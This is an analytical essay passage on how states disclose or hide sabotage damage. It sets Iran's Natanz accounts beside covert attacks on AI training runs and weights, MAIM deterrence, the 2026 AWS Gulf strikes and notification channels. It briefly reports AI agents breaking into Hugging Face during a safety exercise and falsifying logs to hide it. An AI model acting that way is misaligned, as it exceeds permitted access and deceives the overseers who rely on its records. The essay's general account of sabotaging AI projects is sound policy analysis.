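In April 2021, Iran corrected its account within a day, about seven weeks before the IAEA published a full count. The timing fits an engineering check, but outside reports could also have prompted the admission. The New York Times had reported the intelligence officials' nine-month estimate by 12 April, according to ASIS International's *Disruption at Iranian Atomic Site Called 'Nuclear Terrorism'* (2021). Ignorance can't explain why the government spokesman returned to denial on 13 April, after the Foreign Ministry had admitted that centrifuges were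 broken.

Kamalvandi's correction in July 2020 covered both the building's purpose and the damage. Gambrell (2020, *AP report*) reported that analysts identified the building as a centrifuge plant on the day of the fire, before Kamalvandi admitted its purpose. But he conceded significant damage three days before Albright and colleagues published their satellite analysis. He may have expected such images, or he may simply have finished counting the losses.

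A fire in Tehran that nobody reported publicly at the time makes a useful comparison. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2024) examined leaked judicial and intelligence papers about a workshop in the city's Shadabad district, which apparently belonged to the AEOI. According to these papers, arsonists hired by Israel burned it on 28 July 2020. About a year and a half later, state media showed a documentary about what seems to be the same attack, but described the building as a ventilator workshop. If the papers are genuine, the authorities had investigated the fire, so ignorance does not explain their silence. However, the workshop's purpose is still uncertain, and satellite images from August 2020 showed no obvious fire damage in the area.

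After the 2025 bombing, Iranian officials had better reason to say they didn't know what had survived underground, though they could still reach the surface at Natanz. Israel Hayom (2025) reported that by 1 September Iran had removed nearly all of the 24 chillers from two buildings serving the underground plant and was dispersing them. Albright thought Iran was protecting valuable equipment while the plant was out of operation. Removing the chillers would make sense if Iran expected another attack, whether or not it knew how many centrifuges it had left.

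### Documents that would separate the explanations

A denial followed by an admission a day later could mean that engineers had since found the damage, or that officials had tried to protect Iran's position in Vienna and then given up. Timestamped control-room logs from 11 April 2021 and a timestamped copy of the engineers' first damage report would help distinguish between these explanations. If Kamalvandi had a report of broken centrifuges before he spoke, ignorance can't explain his denial. If the report reached him on Monday, little evidence would remain that he made the denial to protect Iran's bargaining position.

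Iranian officials would have had reason to promise a quick recovery whether they wanted to strengthen their bargaining position or protect their credibility at home. Written instructions to Iran's negotiators could distinguish these motives, especially if they told the delegation to hide the losses or gave it a different figure from the public one. Guidance to Iranian broadcasters that mentioned the June election or criticism from parliament would point to the domestic motive.

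Iranian officials may have kept silent about what survived because they didn't know, or because they saw silence as a deterrent. If Iran had completed an internal survey of the bombed halls before Araghchi said that Tehran didn't know how much uranium remained, that would be strong evidence against ignorance. Bargaining is easier to distinguish from deterrence when officials exaggerate their losses because, by Slantchev's reasoning, a state seeking a deal wants to look strong. A survey showing more surviving uranium than officials admitted would therefore favor deterrence over bargaining.

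The IAEA already has some of the evidence on Stuxnet. According to the Zetter excerpt that Ryssdal published, inspectors reported the number of discarded centrifuges to Vienna after each visit. The agency won't officially give the total. Diplomats told reporters it was 900 to 1,000, while Heinonen, who was in the agency's safeguards leadership at the time, guessed 2,000. The inspectors' reports would show how many centrifuges Ahmadinejad's "limited number" really was, but only Iranian records could show whether he knew the figure.

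## What a state with disabled AI systems could hide or disclose

Inspectors at Natanz could count the centrifuges Iran discarded, but sabotage of a state's AI systems might leave no such physical evidence. AI depends partly on files that outsiders can't see and that their owner can quickly copy, so a government could hide damage to them much more easily than Iran could hide its centrifuge losses. The government could hardly hide the bombing of the buildings full of specialized chips that AI also depends on, because satellites can photograph them.

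### What outsiders could see

Data centers are massive and hard to hide, as information technology professor Mike Chapple points out in AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). Those built for AI tend to be far larger than ordinary cloud-computing centers, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. One complex planned in the United Arab Emirates would need 5 gigawatts of power, more than two Hoover Dams produce. Satellites can photograph a burned roof, and infrared images may show whether cooling equipment is still giving off heat. Anyone with access to electricity grid data could see power use fall.

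These signs are ambiguous. Operators may switch off a data center to look for malware, as Iran probably did with some of its cascades. A data center may also draw its usual power while its chips do useless work.

Users notice when an AI service stops, but an operator can often keep it running from another site or replace a damaged model with an older one. An unreleased model has no public users, so damage to the most secret projects would have the fewest outside witnesses.

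Outsiders can see even less of the model itself. A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and developers set them by training the model on many chips for weeks or months. Satellites cannot show whether someone has deleted the weights or whether a backup exists. An attacker could also corrupt a training run without damaging the buildings or stopping the chips. The owner might not notice either, much as Iran's technicians could not at first explain why their centrifuges were failing.

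| What the attackers damage | What outsiders might see | What would stay hidden | Closest parallel at Natanz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building or power supply | Burned roof, less heat, outages | How many chips survived | The 2021 blackout |
| Chips | Outages, orders for replacements | Number broken, number in storage | Centrifuges and spares |
| Stored weights | Perhaps an outage | Whether a copy exists | None |
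| A training run | Perhaps a late release | Whether the run failed, and why | Stuxnet before its discovery |

AI chips are the closest equivalent of centrifuges, since both can be counted and must be replaced when they break. But no international agency counts AI chips as the IAEA counted cascades at Natanz. A model's weights are more like enriched uranium, because they take a long time to produce and are easy to move. Inspectors could check Iran's uranium by comparing what went into the plant with what came out, but this check doesn't work for weights because, unlike uranium, they can be copied.

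It is easier to prove that a model survived than to prove that it didn't. A government could run the model in front of witnesses, which would show that it had at least one copy and enough chips to run it, but not whether it still had enough chips to train a better model. A government that said it had lost the model could never show that no copy remained somewhere else.

### How copies and chips affect recovery

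A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second can transfer it in about 27 minutes. If attackers delete the weights but miss a backup, the owner can restore the model almost at once. Removing the malware and making sure it can't delete the new copy would probably take longer than copying the weights.

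A backup of the weights only partly makes up for destroyed chips. Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and attackers destroy 60,000. With a backup, the state can run its old model on the surviving chips the next day, at 40 percent of its former capacity. But a new training run that would have taken 90 days now takes 225 with or without the backup, if the work divides evenly among the chips.

Replacing chips may also reveal the loss. Hindustan Times reports that the UAE spent years persuading American officials to sell it the most advanced AI chips, and that each gigawatt of AI capacity costs at least $50 billion. A country that relies on the United States for chips would have to tell it roughly how many replacements it needed. Iran, by contrast, made its own centrifuges and could replace them from its own stores.

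A corrupted training run can be slow to repair and hard to see. Developers usually save copies of a model at intervals during training. If attackers begin corrupting a 90-day run on day 40 and the developers notice on day 70, they can return to the copy from day 40 and lose 30 days. If they kept only the copies from the last ten days, all of those are corrupt and they lose all 70 days. Even attackers who knew exactly when their malware started working could not calculate the delay without knowing when the developers found it and which copies they had kept.

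A government that wanted to protect its bargaining position would gain the most from hiding a ruined training run. The other side would hardly care about deleted weights that had a good backup, and satellites would probably reveal a large physical loss of chips.

### The proposal to deter AI projects with sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states should deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The concern is superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that controlled it alone might dominate all the others, and a state that built it and lost control would endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to prevent either outcome.

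Hendrycks and colleagues also think AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. A rival could secretly degrade a training run, attack the computers in a data center or, at the extreme, bomb the data center. If every government knows that its rivals can do this, none should expect to win by racing ahead. They claim that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, though they call it only "a potentially stable deterrence regime".

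One precedent cited for MAIM is American planning in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear program. It shows that leaders consider preventive attacks, but the United States didn't carry one out, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Natanz is an awkward precedent too, because Iran kept enriching uranium despite repeated sabotage. A supporter of MAIM could reply that delay matters more in AI, where a project that falls a few months behind may lose its chance of dominance.

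*Against racing to AGI* (2025) criticizes the proposal, though it also favors slowing down and accepts that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, whereas a race speeds them up. It questions how vulnerable large state-backed projects would be and suggests that AI-driven surveillance could make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be "a dangerously unstable situation".

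In the original proposal, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centers far from cities, and let rivals see into them. A strike on a remote site would kill fewer people, and clear warnings could prevent some misunderstandings. But none of these measures would make covert sabotage work again once defenses had improved. Letting rivals see into data centers could also help them choose targets, which is one of Iran's reasons for refusing inspectors.

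The proposal treats surveillance of rival projects as one of the harder tasks in AI deterrence. It lists surveillance, escalation thresholds and the upkeep of verification as open-ended problems that governments would have to keep working on, while it classes preparing cyberattacks on data centers as a well-defined technical job.

### When the saboteur can't tell whether it succeeded

An attacker who can't see the result of covert sabotage may bomb a project that it has already ruined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker thinks there is a 60 percent chance it has spoiled a rival's training run. A spoiled run delays the rival's next model only 70 percent of the time, because other work sometimes makes up for the loss. After a healthy run, the model is still late 40 percent of the time for ordinary reasons.

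The attacker should raise its estimate that the sabotage worked to 72 percent if the model is late, and lower it to 43 percent if the model is on time. If the attacker will bomb the data center unless it is at least 80 percent sure that the sabotage worked, it will bomb in both cases. If its first estimate was right, six in ten of those attacks will hit a project that the sabotage had already spoiled.

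Admitting the damage might not protect a state from being bombed. A state that expects bombing has reason to overstate its losses, so the attacker would hear the same admission if the AI project were undamaged. The state could invite observers to see its idle chips, but it could restart them after the observers left or continue the work elsewhere.

Bombing gives the attacker evidence that covert sabotage doesn't, because a satellite can photograph a destroyed building. An attacker who needs to be certain the attack worked may therefore prefer bombing from the start. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that states will fall back on missiles if covert sabotage stops working. Iran's example suggests that they might use missiles even while sabotage still works, because they can't see that it has worked.

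Hidden damage would also weaken the general threat that MAIM depends on. If the victim kept quiet, other governments would learn nothing from a successful attack and might conclude that AI projects were hard to sabotage. The attacker could publicize its success, as happened on Israeli radio after the 2021 blackout, but that would put more pressure on the victim to retaliate.

Uncertainty could also make an attacker hold back. An attacker that thinks copies of the model are stored in places it can't find may decide that another attack is pointless. That would favor governments that keep many backups and let their rivals know it, without saying where.

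### The Gulf data centers

The closest documented case involves commercial cloud computing rather than a government's AI project. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their war on Iran, drones hit data centers run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Late the next day, AWS announced that drones had directly struck two of its data centers in the UAE and that another drone had landed near a facility in Bahrain, according to AP. The company reported structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

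AWS did not minimize the damage. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* quotes the company's warning that recovery would be "prolonged given the scale of damage". AWS didn't identify the attacker, although AP attributed the strikes to Iran. By late 3 March, AWS was also reporting progress on repairs in the UAE.

That progress was slow. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reported in mid-September that customers had to move their work to other regions. By then AWS had restored only five services at its damaged Abu Dhabi facility, where more than 130 were still disrupted, and five in Bahrain, where 140 were. The company had given no date for completing the restoration.

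Customers' accounts are better evidence of disrupted services than of damaged machines. Banking apps, financial platforms and corporate services went down across the region. NDTV also blamed the outages for a two-day closure of the UAE stock market and for stranding tens of thousands of air passengers. Those disruptions are a doubtful measure of the damage, because a country under drone and missile attack has other reasons to close its markets and airports.

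AP described the disruption in early March as localized and limited, but the buildings could still have been severely damaged. Cloud companies design their systems so that other data centers can take over when one fails, and AWS advised its customers to move to other data centers. If a bank's service resumed from a server in Europe, its customers could not tell from this whether AWS had repaired anything in Abu Dhabi.

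The long outage is better evidence of physical damage. Hindustan Times infers from it that the damage was severe, which is probably right, though AWS may also have been reluctant to install new equipment where drones could hit it again. The number of disrupted services doesn't show how many chips were broken, just as the number of idle cascades didn't show how many centrifuges were broken.

The UAE government gave outsiders less information than AWS did. Its Foreign Ministry and Abu Dhabi's media office did not answer reporters' questions in September. Industry insiders told the reporters the government had let some organizations move data abroad, despite its usually strict rules about keeping data in the country. People familiar with the matter said officials had also discussed building data centers underground and placing drone defenses near them. These steps suggest the government took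 the damage seriously.

Amazon and the UAE had different incentives to disclose damage. Amazon had to warn customers who could otherwise lose their data, and it could offer them working data centers elsewhere. The UAE was trying to attract AI companies, and a long list of damaged equipment would have made it look unsafe. Iran in 2021 had no customers to warn and no other large plant. Amazon's relative openness is therefore a poor guide to how a government would describe damage to its own secret AI project.

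### What triggers a nuclear notice

Governments have already agreed on when a country must warn others about a nuclear accident. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* explains that they adopted the agreement in 1986, after the Chernobyl disaster. The obligation depends on the danger to other countries rather than the size of the damage.

Under Article 1, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), three conditions must hold:

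1. The accident involves a listed type of facility or activity, such as a reactor or a nuclear fuel cycle facility.
2. It releases radioactive material or is likely to.
3. The release has crossed or may cross a border, and could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The Convention has bound Iran since 9 November 2000, according to the IAEA. Natanz meets the first condition because an enrichment plant is a fuel cycle facility. None of the sabotage there appears to have met the other two.

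Stuxnet broke centrifuges, but there is no public evidence that it caused a release outside the plant. The IAEA (2020) confirmed that the building destroyed in July 2020 held no nuclear material. After the 2021 blackout, Kamalvandi reported "no casualties or contamination", according to Reuters' *Iran reports electrical incident at Natanz nuclear site, no casualties* (2021). According to China Daily (2021), an IAEA spokesman told reporters that day only that the agency knew of the media reports, so he neither confirmed nor contradicted Kamalvandi.

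Taken literally, Zarif's claim that staff had averted a catastrophe describes something closer to an accident Iran would have to report, because the Convention also covers likely releases of radioactive material. But the material would also have had to be able to reach another country, and Natanz is hundreds of kilometers from the nearest border. Iran could lose thousands of centrifuges there without having to notify anyone under the Convention.

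Article 3 lets governments report other nuclear accidents voluntarily. Iran informed the IAEA about the 2020 fire on the day it happened, though the agency didn't specify in its announcement which rule Iran was following. According to the IAEA, Iran reported that the fire was out, that nobody was hurt, that the building had held no radioactive material and that the cause was not yet known. The agency mentioned neither the building's purpose nor its equipment in its summary. Other governments learned that they were in no danger, but not that Iran had lost its main assembly hall for advanced centrifuges.

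When the Convention applies, the state must immediately report the accident's time, nature and, where appropriate, exact location. It must then promptly provide further information, including the facility involved, the assumed or established cause, the characteristics of the release, the weather and any protective measures. The state need supply only what it knows at the time, but it must update this information as the emergency develops. It may also give information in confidence. The required information does not include how much of the facility still works.

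### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China announced a similar idea for AI in September 2026. The White House said they had agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. China's State Council described a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both also announced a regular dialogue, which the White House said would meet again by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

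Earlier talks between the United States and China on AI had produced little. The two governments discussed AI dangers near San Francisco in 2023, but in Switzerland the next year the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, the American national security advisor at the time of the talks, told the newspaper that China naturally saw American proposals to limit a capability "as being a trap". The two governments did agree in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. In the spring of 2026, alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, revived interest in a channel for talks.

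By late November the public still knew little about how the channel would work. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it as a direct line for either government to warn the other about a serious incident, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the alert thresholds were unclear, and public statements did not cover who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

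Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, China promised greater cooperation on AI in its account of the meeting, but the two leaders announced no major breakthrough. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

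In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, technology policy specialist Paul Triolo expected the channel to carry notices when an autonomous AI agent gained unauthorized access to computers in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the two governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI.

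These suggestions fit sabotage of an AI project poorly. An attacker might secretly ruin a training run without using AI or harming anyone except the project's owner. A rule based on harm to others would then let the victim stay silent, as the nuclear convention allowed Iran to do.

A victim of sabotage would face another difficulty with the channel, because the government it notifies might be the attacker. Iran could report to the IAEA, although the Convention requires the agency to pass notices on to other governments. China and the United States would report directly to each other. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, and that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to them.

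### A sample notice

Attackers can endanger other countries while disabling an AI system. Their malware may spread, or they may steal a copy of the weights before deleting the original. Suppose a government finds such malware in its data centers and sends this notice:

> On 4 March we found malicious software in a program that assigns work to AI chips. It can spread to other data centers that use the same program. Operators should disconnect the program and search for the attached file signature. We do not know who wrote the malware. We have found no sign that anyone copied model weights. Our technical contact is available at all hours, and we will send an update within a day.

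A state whose AI systems were disabled by malware could send other countries a notice with the information they need to protect themselves. The notice wouldn't have to reveal how many data centers the malware reached, whether it ruined a training run or when the project will recover. Iran could have sent a similar notice in 2010 to warn other owners of Siemens controllers about Stuxnet, without saying how many centrifuges had broken.

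If the recipient of such a notice wrote the malware, it would still learn that the software had reached its target and that the victim had found it. A recipient with no part in the attack would have reason to suspect damage, and how strongly it should suspect this depends on the circumstances in which governments send such notices.

Suppose the recipient starts out thinking that serious damage is 30 percent likely. The bargaining example had a threshold of 50 percent, above which the opponent made a tougher offer. The same threshold gives three different results here:

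| When governments send notices | If damage is serious | If it is not | Recipient's estimate after a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whenever they find the malware | 80% send one | 80% send one | 30% |
| When the malware threatens others | 80% send one | 40% send one | 46% |
| Mostly when the damage is too big to hide | 80% send one | 20% send one | 63% |

Under the first rule, healthy and damaged states send the notice equally often, so it gives no information about damage. The second rule raises suspicion to just below the threshold. The third, which is roughly what a voluntary system might produce, raises it well above the threshold. A state worried about looking weak should therefore prefer a strict rule that makes every state report often, even when the malware did no harm.

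Even the second rule could hurt a state that others already suspected. If the recipient initially put the chance of damage at 40 percent, the notice would raise that estimate to 57 percent and lead the recipient to make the tougher offer. A damaged state would have a strong reason to break the rule and stay silent, because silence would lower the estimate to about 18 percent if the recipient expected it to follow the rule.

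A state that broke the rule by concealing an attack would risk being found out. A security firm in another country might find the same malware, as one in Belarus found Stuxnet, and other governments could then ask why the victim kept quiet. Discovery is less likely if the malware was built for a single data center, because it may never appear anywhere else. A state could most safely conceal a ruined training run that had no effects abroad.

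The form should also have no line for remaining capability, even an optional one. States whose AI systems still worked would be tempted to write "unaffected", and leaving the line blank would then look like an admission of damage. The nuclear convention has no such line, although it was written to address radiation rather than bargaining.

Updates could reveal as much as the first notice. If a government kept a notice open until its data center was running again, rivals could see how long recovery took. It would reveal less by closing the notice once the danger to others had passed, even if half its chips were still broken.

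### How AI rivals differ from Iran

Iran was weaker than its suspected attackers, so it had reason to avoid a fight it might lose. The United States and China are much closer to equals. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the United States has an advantage in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Either country could respond to sabotage in kind. A government that intends to retaliate might announce its losses to justify the response, whereas Iran's leaders were partly trying to show that they had already retaliated enough.

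Inspectors' centrifuge counts eventually corrected Iran's account of the damage. Without inspectors to count chips or check training runs, a false account of damage to an AI project could stand for years. The lack of inspection would make hiding the damage more useful and an honest account harder to believe.

At Natanz, suspicion quickly fell on one or two governments. After an AI failure, the system's owner might have to suspect criminals, several foreign states, its own engineers and the AI itself. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with models from the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A government that relied on falsified logs could unknowingly misreport its losses and accuse an innocent rival.

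Private companies run many of the most important AI systems, so a government may not control the first public account of damage to them. The AEOI usually spoke first about Natanz, but Amazon was telling customers of its Gulf data centers to leave while the host government could still decide whether to say anything.
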